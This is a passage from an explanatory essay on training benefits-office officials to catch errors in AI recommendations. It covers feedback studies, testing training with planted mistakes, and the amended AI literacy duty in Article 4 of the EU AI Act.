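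In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they were given both rewards and immediate feedback, but officials can seldom tell immediately whether a decision was right. The content of the feedback also matters. Tatasciore and Loft gave 160 students managing simulated vehicles feedback meant to calibrate their trust, but it did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. An official may benefit less from learning that she trusts the software too much than from learning that she missed a date on a particular letter.

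Invented claims with known mistakes can supply that kind of feedback. The office can also use them to judge a training course, by comparing how many planted errors trained and untrained officials catch and how many sound recommendations each group rejects. The planted mistakes need to vary and to resemble the software's real ones. If every test case has a payslip from the wrong month, officials will learn to check dates but may miss other kinds of mistake.

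Unlike a course, changes to the task affect every official every day, including those who joined after the training or have forgotten it. But only an organisation can make them. An applicant who asks a chatbot at home how to fill in the form has no manager to slow him down or test him. Education may be the only help he gets, and the most useful lesson for him is probably a specific one, such as checking any deadline the chatbot gives against the office's website.

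### The duty in Article 4

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to address AI literacy since February 2025. They originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened this duty. The European Commission had proposed removing the duty and leaving AI literacy to itself and the member states, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council of the EU wanted a voluntary approach and the European Parliament a stricter one, and the final text is a binding compromise, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

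Organisations that provide or use AI systems must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf. The measures must take account of those people's technical knowledge and experience, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawyers call this an obligation of means because it requires effort but not a particular result. Organisations should document their training but need not certify each person's competence, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

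The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to a benefits office in the EU, as it was not among the duties postponed until December 2027. National regulators gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can only begin in practice once member states have set the regulators up. The duty does not cover claimants, because Article 4 requires an organisation to support only the people who operate AI systems on its behalf, even though the Act's definition of AI literacy also mentions people affected by AI.

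Critics can fairly say that an office could meet the new duty by keeping a list of who attended a lecture, even if its officials kept signing files without reading them. The best defence of the change is that nobody knows how to guarantee a sufficient level of literacy. Doctors with 20 hours of training still followed bad advice, and a legal duty to produce results might mainly have led organisations to issue certificates. But a law could require organisations to measure the results of training without requiring them to guarantee a particular result.

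The stricter duty in Article 26(2), to have competent and trained people oversee high-risk systems, does not apply until December 2027. Before then, the office could test whether its training works by training half of its officials first and planting ten known errors in each official's queue. If each group had only one official, and the trained one caught five errors while the untrained one caught three, the difference could easily be luck. With 50 officials in each group, the same rates would mean that the trained group caught 250 of 500 errors and the untrained group caught 150, which would be good evidence that the course had improved the officials' checking.
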